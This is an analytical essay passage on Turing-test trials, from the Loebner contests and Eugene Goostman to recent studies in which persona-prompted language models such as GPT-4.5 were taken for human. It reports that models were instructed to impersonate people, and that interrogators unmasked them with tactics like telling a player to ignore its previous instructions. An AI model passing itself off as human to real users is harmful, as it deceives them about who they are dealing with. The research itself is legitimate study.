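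The contest also departed from the 1950 rules in a way that favoured the machines. Turing's interrogator has to choose between the players, but the judges in 2014 could mark each one as human, machine or unsure, and Warwick and Shah count "unsure" about a machine as a wrong identification. They print one of the ten chats that earned Eugene its pass. When asked its weight, Eugene said its grandfather had taught it not to disclose such things, and it also refused to give its qualifications. The judge, an expert on machines, marked both players as human. Under Turing's rules, this judge would have had to pick one as the machine, and might well have picked Eugene.

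Copeland may therefore have conceded too much in 2014, when he described the fifty-year forecast as "coming true", with Turing "just a few years out". In 2009 he and Proudfoot had thought that results from chatbot contests might show the forecast to be over-optimistic. The two remarks are compatible, since a forecast that comes true 14 years late was over-optimistic. But Eugene fooled 10 judges out of 30, a sample so small that a program could easily get the same result if its long-run rate of fooling judges were anywhere between about 19 and 51 per cent. The judges were also free to call both players human. For both reasons, it isn't clear that Eugene fulfilled even the forecast.

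## Chatbot contests and trials of language models

Long before the contest that Goostman entered, Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, founded an annual prize for conversational programs. The first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991, and the series ran until 2019, according to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025). The best program each year received a few thousand dollars, but none won the $25,000 or $100,000 prizes for passing versions of the Turing test.

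Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, describes the first contest, at which he was a referee. The organisers knew that no program had a chance in an unrestricted game, so they let each player keep to a single topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile". The judges, ten members of the public, spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two people. They ranked the eight players from least to most human and drew a line where they thought the humans began.

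The judges classed a program as human in 8 of their 60 verdicts on programs. Five of these mistakes involved the winner, Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation". Three judges took Cynthia Clay, who talked about Shakespeare, for a computer. At least one of them thought that no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

Shieber argues that the contest had no clear purpose, that its design prevented any useful outcome, and that the technology wasn't ready for it. Weintraub's winning program illustrates the problem with the design. Much of the time it repeated the judge's words with the pronouns switched, as the 1960s chatbot ELIZA had done. Because its topic was whimsy, nonsense counted as staying on topic. When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask the program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, or repeating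 questions, but the rules forbade both.

Another flaw was accidental. Faulty equipment had kept two more human players out of the contest, leaving exactly two, the minimum the judges had been told to expect. A judge who mistook Clay for a computer therefore had to count at least one program as human.

Shieber compares the contest with the Kremer prize for human-powered flight, which Henry Kremer set up in 1959 and a team won in 1977. He thinks such a prize works only if its purpose is clear and the task is just beyond current technology. Open conversation was far beyond the technology of 1991, so the organisers made the task easier, and the easier task rewarded Weintraub's loophole. Shieber accepts for the sake of argument that Turing's test is a good test of intelligence, so his objections to the contest hold whether or not Turing was defining thinking.

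### Judges who suspect a machine

Copeland and Proudfoot are less critical of the contest. Their chapter appears in a book edited by Epstein, who had organised the 1991 event, and colleagues. Critics call it illegitimate that the judges questioned the players one at a time and didn't know how many were machines, and Copeland and Proudfoot reply that Turing's 1952 jury works in the same way. They defend the contest only "in these respects" and go on to criticise its format.

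Copeland and Proudfoot think that judges are determined not to let a program fool them. A judge who sees one player at a time can avoid being fooled by answering "machine" whenever in doubt. In the 2000 contest, the judges never mistook a machine for a human, but they mistook a human for a machine ten times. In 2003, judges never rated a machine "definitely a human" and only once rated one "probably a human", but they rated humans "definitely a machine" four times.

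Suppose that judges can't tell a certain machine from a person, and that they are so suspicious that they answer "machine" 80% of the time, whichever they are questioning. The machine then convinces them only 20% of the time, which looks like failure. If the same judges question the machine and a human together and have to say which is which, they can't call both of them machines. Since they can't tell the two apart, they will choose wrongly about half the time.

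This is why Copeland and Proudfoot call the 1950 game fairer to the machine, although it is also harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare two players. For instance, a player that takes equally long over every answer may not seem odd until the interrogator compares its timing with a person's.

Turing had hoped that sometimes putting a man at the other end would stop jurors from simply assuming they were talking to a machine. The figures from 2000 suggest that this wasn't enough, but suspicion can't fully explain them, because the programs were also poor. Judges were less suspicious in 1991, when they called the programs human in 13 per cent of verdicts and the people machines in 15 per cent, although the rules of that contest protected the programs.

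The philosopher Marco Giunti proposes a correction for suspicion that doesn't require a third player. In *ChatGPT-4 and other LLMs in the Turing Test* (2025), he argues that the two-player and three-player formats are both valid. A machine meets what he calls an absolute criterion if judges mistake it for a human at least as often as they recognise a human as one. In the example above, the suspicious judges call both the machine and the people human 20 times in 100, so the machine passes. In the three-player game, the machine passes if the interrogator calls it human at least 50 per cent of the time, because each time he does so he also calls the human a machine.

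If Giunti is right, the unfairness that Copeland and Proudfoot noticed comes from the scoring, not from questioning players one at a time. But Turing proposed no correction to the scoring in 1952, so their objection applies to the test as he described it then.

### Why the judges should not be experts

Turing wanted no experts on machines in his 1952 jury. The Loebner organisers followed this rule in 1991 by advertising for judges in a newspaper and choosing people with no special expertise in computer science. The rule made a difference, since Shieber reports that computer experts could easily tell the programs from the people.

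Turing did not explain the rule when he stated it, but it fits his 1948 remark that people who know the rules a machine follows are less inclined to think it intelligent. An expert's verdict might therefore reflect general knowledge of programs rather than how well this one imitates a person.

Copeland and Proudfoot use the rule to answer what they call "fiendish expert" objections, which claim that an expert could always unmask the computer by asking the right question. For example, psychologists have found that people sometimes think it more probable that a woman called Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is a mistake because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. An interrogator who knew this could ask both players about Linda and identify the one who reasoned correctly as the computer. Copeland and Proudfoot's reply, a reasonable guess, is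 that Turing would probably also have excluded experts on human psychology had he known of these experiments.

The psychologist Robert French raised the best-known objections of this kind in 1990. He argued that only a machine that experienced the world as we do was likely to succeed in the game. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word more quickly if they have just seen "bread". An interrogator could measure many such effects in a group of people the day before, and then see which player's reaction times matched theirs. Copeland and Proudfoot's reply seems sufficient. They say that Turing's interrogator may only ask questions, and that letting her time the players' reactions would be no more justified than letting her measure their magnetic fields.

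In French's other example, which is harder to dismiss, the interrogator asks the players to rate, say, "Flugly" as a surname for a glamorous film star. Copeland and Proudfoot call this another expert's question, but anyone could ask it, and most people could interpret the answer. Their better reply is that the computer, which Turing allowed "all sorts of tricks", could pose as someone who would be expected to do badly, such as a tourist from rural Japan on a first trip overseas.

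But Goostman used the same trick by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Temtsin and colleagues, who include Proudfoot, complain that this may have made judges more tolerant of its limitations. If a program may legitimately pose as a tourist, it may also pose as a boy. It would be fairer to complain that a few minutes is too short for judges to see through such a disguise.

### GPT-4.5, LLaMa and GPT-5

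Large language models, which learn to produce text from statistical patterns in writing, are a far stronger test of French's claim than the Loebner programs were. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators question a model and a human at the same time on a split screen. After up to five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was human. The players were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited online through Prolific, which pays research participants. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator, and the analysis covered 1,023 games.

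Jones and Bergen gave some of the models only a basic prompt, telling them that they were about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. Other models also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They included ELIZA to check that the interrogators could recognise a weak program.

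The first results circulated as a preprint in 2025. The version published in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, in May 2026 adds 396 games that lasted 15 minutes, with 205 new participants from Prolific. OpenAI had by then withdrawn GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 replaced it. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
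|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28 | 42 | – |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic prompt | 26 | 47 | – |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17 | 25 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 17 |

Across both groups in the five-minute games, GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73 per cent of the time and LLaMa-3.1 with the persona won 56 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for ELIZA and 21 per cent for GPT-4o. Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators do no better than chance at telling it from a person. By this standard, GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1 and GPT-5 all passed when given the persona.

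These models did well against ordinary interrogators without having lived human lives, so French was wrong about what that takes. His special questions might still expose a model, because few interrogators asked anything like them. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were most often right when they typed something bizarre or told the player to ignore its previous instructions, tactics much like the trickery the Loebner organisers had banned. People who said they knew more about language models did no better than others, but Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts, and they suggest doing so next.

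Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36 per cent of its games. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able "to figure out what it would take" to appear so. This limitation doesn't disqualify them, because Turing's forecast was about people programming computers to play the game well, and writing a prompt is a way of doing that.

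Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person so often that, in one sense, it was distinguishable from a person. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each player with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. Some chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude to be an AI.

The kind of suspicion that Copeland and Proudfoot described also seems to depend on the period and the program. Jones and Bergen cite an earlier two-player study in which judges could answer "machine" whenever they were in doubt, yet took GPT-4o, with a persona, for a human 77 per cent of the time.

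Jones and Bergen suggest that the game now tests humanlikeness, not intelligence directly. Copeland and Proudfoot could accept part of this, since they take the game to test how well a machine imitates the human brain's intellectual behaviour, not intelligence in general. But a few minutes of small talk covers very little of that behaviour, so on their view these games are small and rather narrow samples of the open-ended game, even though the machines did well in them.

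### A trial with Copeland and Proudfoot's scoring rule

Temtsin and colleagues based their trial on the reading of Turing that Copeland and Proudfoot defend. Proudfoot is one of the four authors, and they thank Copeland for contributing to the study's origin and interpretation. They first published their results in January 2025 and revised the paper in August 2026.

The researchers ran two kinds of game at the University of Canterbury. In one, GPT-4-Turbo posed as a human. In the other, which set the pass mark, a man posed as a woman. The interrogator exchanged messages with both players on separate laptops, with no time limit, and then labelled the laptops with sticky notes. People from the computer science and philosophy departments could not play in the computer game, and people with expertise in psychology could not play in the man-woman game. The researchers excluded ten games because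 of server failures or misunderstandings, which left 37 of each kind. These had 185 participants in total, none of whom played twice.

The interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games and the man in 16, so the men fooled them 57 per cent of the time. GPT-4-Turbo failed by a wide margin, as it would have with a fixed pass mark of 50 or even 30 per cent. The men's score was not significantly different from chance, and Temtsin and colleagues concede that their statistics give no reason to prefer one benchmark to another. They recommend the man-imitates-woman game because it is closer to what Turing wrote.

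They conclude that it is premature to say that language models have passed the Turing test, and suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier successes. Their interrogators took about 14 minutes on average in the computer game and 24 in the man-woman game, so a five-minute limit would have cut most games short. But the length of a game did not significantly affect whether the interrogator was right, and the interrogators were right in all four games that ended within five minutes.

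Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games don't settle the matter either. Temtsin and colleagues point out that the models passed by a smaller margin in 15 minutes than in five, and ask what would happen with still more time. GPT-5's score can't be compared directly with GPT-4.5's because they are different models. LLaMa-3.1 played in both studies and fell from 65 to 56 per cent among Prolific participants, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. Interrogators in the five-minute studies also did better against LLaMa-3.1 when games ran longer, which is some further evidence that time helps.

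The choice of model and prompt probably explains more of the difference between the two trials. GPT-4-Turbo is an older model than GPT-4.5. Temtsin and colleagues told it to pose as a student at their university, to make grammatical errors and to answer "in formal language". Jones and Bergen asked for slang, and their interrogators cited linguistic style more often than any other kind of reason for their verdicts. The closest match to GPT-4-Turbo in their study is GPT-4o with the basic prompt, which also failed badly.

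The interrogators also differed. Those in Christchurch sat in a supervised room and played once, after a practice session, while the others played several games online. The trials differ in too many ways for either to refute the other. Neither GPT-4.5's success in five minutes nor GPT-4-Turbo's failure shows whether GPT-4.5 would pass a game without a time limit. The newest model in either trial is GPT-5, so neither shows how later models would do.

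### How strict should a test be?

In their August 2026 revision, Temtsin and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no earlier study had followed Turing's instructions precisely. They object that all the other trials limited the time and most used a benchmark that Turing never set. Online trials also give researchers no control over the players' surroundings. The objections about time and benchmarks depend on Copeland and Proudfoot being right that Turing's five minutes were part of a forecast and that the man-woman game is the scoring rule. Jones and Bergen, by contrast, say that Turing suggested five minutes as the length of the test.

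Restrepo Echavarría complained in a 2025 paper that nobody had carried out even a minimally serious Turing test, and then ran ten seven-minute games with ChatGPT-4. The interrogator identified it in nine. According to Temtsin and colleagues, Restrepo Echavarría concluded that ChatGPT-4's probability of passing was 0.98 per cent. But this figure is the probability that an interrogator who decided by tossing a coin would be wrong exactly once in ten games, not the probability that ChatGPT-4 would pass.

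Giunti replies that the complaint rests on rigid criteria and that the data are too limited to show that ChatGPT-4 fails. He distinguishes the theoretical standard for passing, which is defined by probabilities, from experimental results, which can only help us estimate those probabilities. He also proposes relative criteria, which measure how close a machine comes to human performance, so a trial can be informative even if the machine doesn't pass.

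Giunti's approach seems more useful than asking whether a trial followed every instruction, since Turing left many details open and Temtsin and colleagues had to fill them in. A departure from the rules matters if it could have changed the result. The time limit in Jones and Bergen's trial might have done so. The missing man-woman game matters less for GPT-4.5, because men would have had to fool the same interrogators in more than 73 per cent of games for GPT-4.5 to fail. It matters more for LLaMa-3.1, which scored 56 per cent, almost exactly what the men scored in Christchurch.
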